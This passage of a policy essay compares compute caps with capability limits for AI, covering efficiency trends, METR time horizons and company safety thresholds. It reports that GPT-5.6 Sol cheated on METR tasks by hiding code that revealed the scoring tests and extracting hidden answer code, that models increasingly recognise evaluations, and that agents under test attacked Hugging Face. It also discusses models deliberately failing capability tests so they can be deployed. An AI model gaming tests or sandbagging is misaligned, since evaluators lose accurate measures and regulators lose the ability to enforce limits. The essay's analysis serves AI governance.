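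The highest rates come from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of superintelligent AI. Using models released between 2023 and 2025, it measures how fast the smallest training compute needed to reach each score on a combined index of ten benchmarks has fallen. The median across scores is 16× a year and a weighted average is about 60×. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000×, which led one commenter to call the method unreliable. The researcher's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. The commenter's forecast for one score still implied a 13-fold fall.

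Training compute and inference compute don't fall at the same rate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) uses a rule of thumb that inference compute grows roughly with the square root of training compute. If the same relationship holds when training compute falls, a 16-fold annual reduction in training compute gives a 4-fold reduction in inference compute, and a 60-fold reduction gives about 8-fold. The 43-fold margin would then last 2.7 years in the first case and 1.8 in the second, about twice as long as in the table.

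The rule is least reliable for the models that should concern a regulator most. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce a model that needs far less compute to run than the rule predicts. Reasoning models need more, because they reach a score with less training compute partly by writing long chains of thought. This extra inference offsets some of the measured reduction in training compute and means that fewer workers can run under an inference cap.

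### What prices add

Token prices at least reflect the cost of running models. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) found that the price per token at a fixed benchmark score fell by between 9× and 900× a year depending on the score, with a median of about 50×. But newer models often write more tokens per task, so a lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper.

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year among the models that offered the best value. They also looked only at open-weight models, which anyone may download and host, because competing hosts can't charge much above cost. Dividing the fall in cost for these models by the fall in hardware prices left a factor of about 3× a year.

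That 3× is the closest published figure to what the formula needs, and it seems to match Ho's 3× for training only by coincidence. It still includes some savings from keeping chips busier, which allow more work under a cap on peak compute but not under a cap on delivered compute. It is also based on two benchmarks, one of science questions and one of competition mathematics, because too few open models had results on the software benchmark.

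Epoch AI has since published a higher estimate. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given score fell 47 percent a quarter, or 13× a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 spent about 30 cents per question to score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched the score less than 18 months later for about 0.04 cents. If hardware became 30 percent cheaper each year, the historical rate that Keep the Future Human cites, a 13× fall in price would correspond to about a 9× fall in compute, or less if sellers also cut their profit margins.

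Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu's index of list prices for 496 models, adjusted for capability, shows the price per token falling about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, or by a factor of 1.7 annually. Other reasonable adjustments gave factors of 1.4 to 2.4. The data did not establish a fall in the price of a completed task, which would be closer to what a cap designer wants. They can't rule one out either, since the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's cost frontier.

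Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index covers all models on sale, whereas an operator limited by a cap would choose the most efficient one. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell by just 1.6× to 2.3× a year. Adjusting for token use does not explain the gap, because newer models tend to use more tokens. The choice of benchmarks and the period covered probably account for much of the rest.

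| Study | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training compute | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute | 6 (1 to 50) |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Training compute | 16 to 60 |
| Cottier and colleagues | Price per token at a fixed score | 50 (9 to 900) |
| Roodman | Price of a fixed score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed score | 5 to 10 |
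| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | Compute for a fixed score, roughly | 3 |
| Zhu | Price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4) |

A regulator could reasonably take 3× as the central estimate and plan for 10×, at which the 43-fold margin lasts 1.6 years.

How fast costs fall also depends on how new the capability is. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the Epoch AI study, reports that the cost of achieving a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. These rates are equivalent to about 75× and 5× a year. If the decline slows steadily between those two points, the cost falls 43-fold in just over a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with rates of 31× a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7× for the lowest.

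Part of the early drop in price may come from the loss of a short-lived premium that the first seller can charge, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes. In that case, the compute needed falls more slowly than the price. Even so, a legislature that sets its cap just after a dangerous ability appears, which is when it is most likely to act, should expect the cap to weaken more in the first year than in any later one.

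### Scheduled reductions

A legislature could write the decline into the law, so that the cap falls by a factor r every year without a further vote. Efficiency then uses up the margin only to the extent that it outruns the schedule:

years the margin lasts = ln M ÷ (ln g − ln r)

If a schedule lowers the cap 3× a year and efficiency actually grows 6× a year, the 43-fold margin lasts 5.4 years, compared with 2.1 years under a fixed cap. Under the same schedule, the margin lasts 2.2 years if efficiency grows 16× a year and 1.3 years if it grows 60×. If efficiency grows 3× a year or less, the margin lasts as long as the schedule runs.

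Overestimating efficiency growth makes the cap needlessly strict, and the error compounds. If the law cuts the cap by a factor of 6 each year but efficiency grows only 3×, the permitted workforce halves every year, and the 230 workers in the example become 7 after five years. With annual cuts, the margin shrinks by a factor of g before each cut, so the starting margin must be g times larger than if the cap fell continuously. At 6× a year, quarterly cuts reduce this extra factor from 6 to about 1.6.

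A falling cap doesn't have to reduce an operator's output. If a company's models become more efficient as fast as the cap falls, it can do the same work each year with a third of the previous year's FLOP/s and use its spare chips for unconnected customers. If its models become only 2× more efficient each year while the cap falls 3×, it loses a third of its AI workers annually. This gives every company under the cap a strong reason to invest in efficiency, but more efficient models also make hidden systems more powerful once they are stolen or published.

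The advantage of a schedule is that the cap falls without further action. Companies that want to slow the cuts have to persuade a legislature to act, whereas under a fixed cap the people who want it lower have to do the persuading.

### Reductions triggered by measurement

An agency could keep testing the most efficient models it can find and recompute the cap from each new result, using the same margin, instead of guessing g.

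The weak point is the delay between a measurement and the date the new cap takes effect. If the delay is D years, efficiency grows by a factor of g^D, and the margin needs to be larger by that factor. According to Keep the Future Human, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. At 3× a year, compute per worker falls 47-fold in that time, which would use up the whole 43-fold margin before the first correction. At 6× it falls more than 500-fold. If an agency could reset the cap within three months under powers it already had, the margin would need to be only 1.3 times larger at 3× a year, 1.6 times at 6×, and 2.8 times even at 60×.

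Progress is also uneven. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when it first included cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 it did not fall. An agency that averaged its measurements over a year to reduce noise would be slow to react to these sudden drops. It would do better to react to the most efficient model it has tested, even if this causes an occasional false alarm.

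Measured efficiency also depends on which tests are used. Zhu found patterns consistent with leaks into training data in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of the index it cut the yearly fall in price from 2.4× to 1.5×. A model trained on the test questions looks like a cheaper worker than it is, so this error would push the cap too low. An agency can limit the error by writing new tasks and keeping them secret.

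If a published gain in efficiency triggers a lower cap for the whole industry, a developer has good reason to keep the technique secret and submit its second-best model for testing. The agency would therefore need the right to inspect models that companies use only internally. Without that right, it can test open-weight models on its own hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that open-weight models perform a few months to a year behind the frontier, so if their efficiency lags by the same interval, the agency should divide its result by up to another year's growth in efficiency.

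### Expiry dates and the power to adjust

An expiry date forces a legislature to revisit the cap. But if the cap itself expires, a deadlocked legislature leaves no limit at all, just when each AI worker equivalent needs the least compute. It is safer to put the expiry date on operators' permission to run systems up to the cap. A much lower limit would then apply after that date unless lawmakers had approved a new one.

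The erosion formula gives a sensible length for the term. If the legislature is willing to lose half the margin, in powers of ten, before it has to decide again, the term is half the margin's lifetime:

term = ½ × ln M ÷ ln g

For the 43-fold margin, that is 1.7 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, about a year at 6×, and eight months at 16×, which is shorter than many legislative sessions.

Chips could enforce an expiry date themselves. Keep the Future Human describes metered inference, in which a "governor" licenses a chip to perform a certain amount of computation and the chip stops when the allowance runs out. If the allowances are small, a new cap would reach every licensed machine within one renewal period, without building inspections. This would shorten only the last part of the delay, since someone would still have to choose the new cap.

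Under Aguirre's proposal, an international agency may lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if it can do so safely, for example with provable guarantees. He doesn't say how often the agency should review the limits or how it should measure improvements in algorithms. The agency and its member states agree on the initial limits through discussion. If each cut required the same procedure, a government whose companies lead the industry could delay it indefinitely.

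The agency's discretion works better with a default schedule. The treaty could lower the cap by 3× a year and let the agency speed up the cuts immediately on its own evidence, but require both evidence and a vote to slow them. A mistaken cut would then reduce output somewhat until members reversed it, and the scheduled cuts would continue if members deadlocked.

### Released models and faster chips

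Developers can't recall an open-weight model after publishing it. If the model does a given job using 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the compute needed per AI worker for that job can't rise again, even if governments halt all further research. Outsiders can also keep improving the model by fine-tuning it or storing its parameters in fewer bits. Lowering the cap would still limit law-abiding companies that run the model, but not a group that has copied the files and bought its own machines.

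The hardware those groups need is also shrinking. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. That finding is for one copy of a model on one card, and running thousands of workers takes more. Still, under the most cautious estimate, a dozen gaming cards at peak speed would be enough for 10,000 workers today. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the same 10,000 would need four cards after one year and one after a little over two.

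Under a delivered cap, faster chips alone do not allow more workers to run, because a FLOP counts the same on any machine. Under a peak cap they can, if the new chips have faster memory and spend less time waiting. Faster chips also change the size and price of a cluster that reaches the cap. By Aguirre's figures for B200 chips, a cluster at his cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would cost about 500 million dollars. If hardware becomes 30 percent cheaper each year, that cluster would cost about 84 million dollars after five years. If the cap has also fallen by a factor of 3 each year to keep the number of workers constant, a cluster at the new limit would cost about 350,000 dollars, which a small company could afford.

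A regulator therefore has to choose between two problems. If the cap stays fixed, inspectors can keep looking for fairly large sites, but each site can hold more workers every year. If the cap falls to keep the number of workers constant, the sites shrink until nobody can find them. Energy efficiency makes this worse, because inspectors find hidden sites partly by their power and cooling. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, cites an estimate that chips could still do about 200 times more computation per joule with present technology. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would then need about 50 kilowatts instead of the current 10 megawatts or so. That is about what a fast charger supplies to one electric car.

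### Trading training compute for inference compute

An operator can also get more work out of a capped system without waiting for better algorithms, by spending more on training. Epoch AI describes the exchange with a simple formula:

output ∝ I × T^c

Here I is inference compute, T is training compute, and c is the number of powers of ten of inference that one power of ten of training can replace. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, a company that holds its inference at the cap and trains with ten times as much compute gets ten times the output. It could do this by distillation, or by training a small model for much longer than would be cheapest overall.

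Unlike ordinary efficiency growth, trading more training compute for less inference compute can lower inference needs in a single step, so one large training run could use up a tenfold margin in a few months. Frontier training costs have risen about 3.5× a year since 2020, according to the Hindustan Times article, so the measured fall in inference costs presumably already includes some of this effect, and a regulator who simply added the two would count that part twice. Epoch AI says the trade typically works over a few powers of ten, beyond which more training no longer makes up for less inference.

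A training cap prevents much of this substitution of training compute for inference compute. Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP training limit applies alongside the inference cap. Keep the Future Human counts the training of a larger model toward the total of any model distilled from it, so a company could not use distillation to avoid the limit. The limit was above the training compute of any existing model when he wrote, so developers still had some room to train more and use less compute at inference.

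When the training cap binds, operators shift toward using more inference per task. They can let a model reason at greater length, try many answers and keep the best, or search through possible plans. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees that these costs recur with every use, but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. While it lasts, the burden helps the regulator because each AI worker uses more of the inference cap.

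A tighter inference cap leaves an operator less room to make up for a smaller training run by using more inference per worker. At Epoch AI's median estimate, Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s allows about 6 million workers, so an operator could use a thousand times more inference on each and still run 6,000. Under the cautious cap of 3.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same increase would leave too little compute for even one worker.

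### How much efficiency remains to be found

Forethought estimates that software could still raise the effect of a given amount of compute by about 12 powers of ten, which suggests that progress won't run out soon and make the schedule easier to keep. The estimate assumes that a human learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ FLOP and that GPT-6 will need about 10²⁹, which leaves five powers of ten before models learn as efficiently as people do. Better learning material and better algorithms than the brain's add another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15.

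Efficiency gains of 12 powers of ten would take about 15 years at 6× a year, 25 at 3×, and less than 7 at 60×. But the estimate of 12 is for training, and inference efficiency can't improve as much. Epoch AI points out that no system could produce an original token with less than about one FLOP. It estimates that GPT-5 uses 1 to 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so even reaching this extreme floor would cut compute per token by less than 12 powers of ten. By the square-root rule, 12 powers of ten in training would give 6 in inference.

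Even an efficiency gain of six orders of magnitude would be too large for a compute cap to follow. Compute per worker would fall from 1.7 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, so a system of 10,000 workers would need 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, a small fraction of what an ordinary laptop can do. The cap would affect everyday devices long before that. Even a cap set at the median estimate with no safety margin would fall to the speed of one gaming card after 5.7 years if efficiency improved 3× a year, or 3.5 years at 6×. Keep the Future Human allows for this outcome and says that closing the gate might then require rules based on risk or capability.

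## Defining the limit by what a system can do

A law could limit what an AI system can do without limiting how much compute its operator uses. Legislators could write this capability limit as a threshold of ability, a maximum length of task the system can complete alone, or a maximum amount of human work it completes per hour. Only the last resembles a count of workers.

### Aguirre's tiers of ability

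An ability threshold applies rules to any system that reaches a stated level of skill. Keep the Future Human proposes a set of such thresholds in its appendix, based on autonomy, generality and intelligence, which Aguirre considers most dangerous in combination. He counts a system as strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks that matter in the real world without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A system with strong generality has a wide range of uses, performs tasks its developer did not specifically train it for, and can learn new ones. A system with strong intelligence matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do so across a broad range of tasks.

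| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus features such as a kill switch |
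| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s in inference | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Going by Aguirre's examples, AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), a self-driving car and GPT-4 would each be strong in one property and fall in tier RT-1. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, is strong in generality and intelligence, so its developer would have to register it and pay for audits. A narrow system with expert knowledge of viruses would face lighter rules than MuZero, though Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a system should probably go in a higher tier.

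The definition of autonomy makes some models hard to place. Aguirre lists o3 as strong in intelligence, and it is surely as general as GPT-4, so it belongs in at least RT-2. It moves to RT-3 if someone could easily make it carry out long tasks alone. That depends on the software other people write around it, so its tier could change without its developer doing anything.

Tiers RT-0 to RT-3 do not depend on how many copies of a model are running. Ten thousand linked copies of an RT-2 model are still in RT-2, so these tiers cannot keep a system below a danger line measured in workers. Only RT-4 prohibits anything outright, and its trigger is compute.

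### A limit on the length of task

The length of a task here means the time a skilled person needs for it. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation now measures it. For most tasks, METR pays experts to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

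chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A law could prohibit any system whose horizon exceeds, say, 40 hours, a normal working week.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, and METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also does not depend on the number of tasks. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work between them. A 40-hour limit would therefore restrict systems that can pursue a long project without anyone checking on them, but it would let an operator put a million agents on one-hour tasks.

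The law would have to say how reliably a system must succeed at a task before it counts as able to do it. If the worry is a single break-in, a system that succeeds one time in three may be dangerous enough, provided its operator can retry and recognise a success. But retries help less than they would if attempts were independent. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. Even unlimited retries might therefore solve only about two thirds of these tasks.

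### A limit on measured work

A work limit would restrict the human hours of tasks that a whole system completes in an hour:

work rate = human hours of completed tasks ÷ hours taken

Suppose a regulator gives a system 1,000 different tasks, each of which takes a skilled person an hour, and the system completes all of them in one hour.

1,000 tasks × 1 human hour ÷ 1 hour = 1,000 workers on those tasks

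A system that does 1,000 worker-hours of work in one hour counts as 1,000 workers, whether it runs at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the compute 1,000 workers need at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, or at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the compute they need on the brain estimate. If it finished the same work in 15 minutes, it would count as 4,000 workers, even if only 1,000 agents were running.

No government, company or researcher seems to have proposed a limit in this form. It combines METR's way of timing tasks with the idea of a worker equivalent. The closest idea in Aguirre's essay, Keep the Future Human, is metered inference. The essay suggests metering time, FLOP or possibly tokens, which measure use rather than finished work.

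OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If those tasks average three hours, a batch of 1,000 would have produced 690 human hours of completed work in March and 1,380 in October. If each batch took an hour to run, the measure would put the system at 690 workers in March and 1,380 seven months later, whether or not it used more chips. The 1,000 results would still need checking to find the good ones, and the calculation should include any time people spend on that.

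Counting completed tasks also handles duplicated effort, like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a work limit would count each result once. But it counts an hour of translation the same as an hour of virology unless the law names the tasks. Like a headcount, it also doesn't measure how fast a system does work that has to proceed in order, and it still needs a rule for where one system ends and another begins.

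Testing a large system at full load is expensive. For a danger line of 10,000 workers, an hour-long test needs 10,000 different one-hour tasks. Timing one person on each would take 10,000 hours, about five years of full-time work, and cost $0.5 million to $1 million at the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for an engineer. METR usually times several people per task, which would raise the cost. A government could afford this, but its agency would need fresh tasks whenever the old ones leaked. It would be cheaper to test a hundred chips and scale the result up to the whole system, but this still means converting compute to workers, although with a measured figure instead of a guess.

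### The case for capability limits

In Aguirre's account, compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Limiting capability directly removes the first of these steps. This is hard to dispute, but capability can still be a poor proxy for harm, since a system may be able to do something dangerous and never do it.

The next assumption is that testers can measure a system's ability without knowing how much compute a worker needs. If they can, the regulator doesn't have to convert compute into workers, a conversion on which published estimates differ more than three-thousandfold. A legislature that wants no system to exceed 10,000 workers could write that number into the law, with no need for the cautious anchor or the margin for compute per worker.

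Supporters can add that a limit of 10,000 workers still allows 10,000 as AI becomes more efficient, whereas a fixed compute cap allows more every year. However, as with a falling compute cap, the systems at the limit get smaller and more numerous, and inspectors would have to test them all.

The tests also go out of date. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes a doubling time of 129 days from METR's data, and at that rate horizons would grow from two hours to 16 in about 13 months. Testers would then need new tasks, each of which takes experts weeks to design and days to complete.

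Finally, the tests have to be accurate enough to decide whether a system is over the limit. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a regulator that avoids the uncertainty of converting compute into worker equivalents still faces uncertainty in measuring what a system can do.

### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

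METR normally counts cheating as failure, and on that basis it estimated the model's 50 percent horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, when METR discarded the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Under a 40-hour limit, the model would be legal by METR's usual method and illegal by either alternative. The interval around the 71-hour estimate spans a factor of almost 900, wider than the 750-fold interval that Epoch AI gives for the number of workers OpenAI could run.

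METR regards none of the three figures as robust. The usual method is also questionable for a safety rule, because it lowers the measured ability of a model that breaks out of its test. Breaking out does not show that the model can do the task, but a regulator might worry more about that skill than about the ability to do the task.

Cheating also inflates other models' scores on long tasks. In METR's Frontier Risk Report for February and March 2026, as summarised by Metavert, reviewers judged that at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

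The suite also has very few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded it in January from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more and only 5 take 16 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR puts at about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often expert guesses than measurements.

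### Fifty percent or eighty

The choice of reliability level matters as much as the treatment of cheating. The table gives the horizons that Metavert read from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column shows the result of applying METR's curve to each pair of horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance of success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 41 percent |
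| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 44 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 44 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 45 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 56 percent |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 65 percent |

An eight-hour limit at 50 percent reliability would prohibit Claude Opus 4.6 and allow Gemini 3.1 Pro, while a 75-minute limit at 80 percent would do the reverse. A strict limit can also treat models very differently when their chances of finishing a task are similar. Opus's 50 percent horizon is almost twice Gemini's, but its chance of finishing an eight-hour task is only 11 percentage points higher, as the last column shows.

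Requiring higher reliability widens the range further. The curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR does not publish horizons at that level because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could skew the results. A law prohibiting any system with a fair chance of success would cover most leading models today, but it would cover almost nothing if it applied only to systems that are nearly always right.

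### What an hour of human work means

The human times also contain errors, although METR treats each task's time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and allowing for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so METR's data are much better for estimating how fast ability grows than for judging whether a model is above a given line.

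Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A system can go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A limit set within the 2-to-30-minute range would be nearly arbitrary, because a small improvement could move a system across the whole range.

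METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs because they are self-contained and a program can score them. They come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Success rates vary widely even within one company's research. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs, 35 percent of launching them and 25 percent of writing the code that serves models to users.

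On real research, OpenAI's agents in October still failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours. They were presumably at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR's lowest estimate was 11.3 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such in-house data that METR's chart, and the forecasts built on it, greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can complete, and that the gap is growing. He attributes this to a selection effect, since evaluators can only use tasks that a machine can mark. For a regulator this error is on the safe side, because a limit based on machine-marked tasks would catch systems before they could do messier work.

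METR's later results support part of this criticism. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but their lengths are estimates, so the problem Cotra described returns.

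A yes-or-no test of one dangerous skill avoids some of these difficulties. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks AI systems' success on simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers. A regulator could prohibit any system that passes such a test. But passing a simplified version does not prove that the system could do the real task, and the regulator would still have to choose the success rate that counts as passing.

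### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one of OpenAI's training runs. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation.

Deliberate underperformance on tests matters more for a capability limit than for ordinary testing. If a developer may not run a system that passes a threshold, a model that prefers to be deployed has a reason to fail, and the developer has a reason to help it fail. The developer could train the model to do badly on the test tasks or give the testers poor software to run it with. No law sets such a limit, so nobody has shown a leading model evading one this way.

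METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, since the model might have learned to hide them. It also thinks the usual pre-release test cannot settle whether a model is hiding them, and that doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

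### What companies do when a model crosses a threshold

AI companies already use ability thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called Critical in areas such as cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and Reuters reported that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra the first model to reach the level. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities.

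Crossing the threshold changed who could use the model and under what safeguards, but did not keep the model off the market. Such a company threshold works like Aguirre's RT-3, where a strong system may run if its developer can argue that it is safe. It differs from an inference cap, which no system may exceed, whatever its safeguards.

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical level for AI self-improvement. It had no robust time horizon estimate for the model, so it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The judgement may well be right, but a legal limit enforced this way would depend on the developer's own figures.

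Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which was her interpretation of the report and the policy, not a ruling by the company.

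In the same investigation, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly six times the measured increase in the pace of progress. The two figures are compatible because research also has to wait for experiments to run, and people tend to overrate their own tools. A work limit based on staff reports would still be about six times stricter than one based on progress.

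Outsiders can check little of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say how much AI was speeding up the research. Evaluators get access only on the companies' terms. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

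### Testing a system that already exists

A compute cap can stop an operator before a system runs, because inspectors can count chips in advance. An ability test requires a system that already exists, so the developer has to build it before judging whether it is safe, which Aguirre's precautionary argument warns against. Testing can also do damage, as when agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face.

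Supporters can reply that a system can be tested before it is finished. A developer could test the model at intervals during training and stop when it approaches the limit. For a work limit, the operator could start with a hundred agents, measure their output, and add more in steps. Neither method helps much if an ability appears suddenly, but a regulator could require smaller steps near the limit.

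A limit could also rely on forecasts. Aguirre's tiers already do so implicitly, because a developer of an RT-3 system needs approval before training, when nobody knows whether the model will be strong in all three properties. METR's trend helps somewhat. Its doubling time of 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158, implies that horizons grow between 2.2-fold and 3.4-fold in six months, which is a narrow range compared with the uncertainty about any one model's horizon today. But trends change. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

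A test at release would come too late, since companies use their best models internally first. According to the Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and training runs for three of them ended between July and October. thezvi notes that including such models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×. A capability limit therefore has to cover internal use, and testers need access to models the public doesn't know about.

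Slow testing adds to the delay. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, and the trend rises by less than 10% in that time. But METR added no new models to its public chart between 8 May and early October, and the trend implies that horizons more than doubled over those five months.

### Abilities that a test misses

A test can show that a system has an ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. Testers may have too little time, use weak agent software, or stop the model before it has written enough tokens to finish. METR tries to avoid these problems by adjusting the software on a small set of practice tasks and checking whether the model ran out of tokens. But customers will later put far more effort into getting results from the model than METR could, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Aguirre advises assuming that users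 will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model, and that even closed models will spread unless their security is very strong.

A compute cap does not have this problem, because it limits an operator whether or not anyone has discovered what the system can do. The best way to address the problem with a capability limit is to add a margin. A regulator who wants no system above a 40-hour horizon could act at 10 hours, use the upper end of the confidence interval, and count cheating as success unless the developer shows otherwise. By those rules GPT-5.6 Sol would be far over the limit, and so would Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval extends to 66 hours. As with a compute cap, the margin would also prohibit systems that are probably harmless.

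A work limit on short, well-specified tasks could have a much smaller margin. The main error would be in the human times, which could be off by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction, and testers can reduce it by timing more people. On those tasks, the measure is far better than any estimate from compute. But a rule covering only those tasks would largely leave out long projects and research judgement, which are harder to measure and probably contribute more to the risk of catastrophe.

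### Verifying a rival's systems

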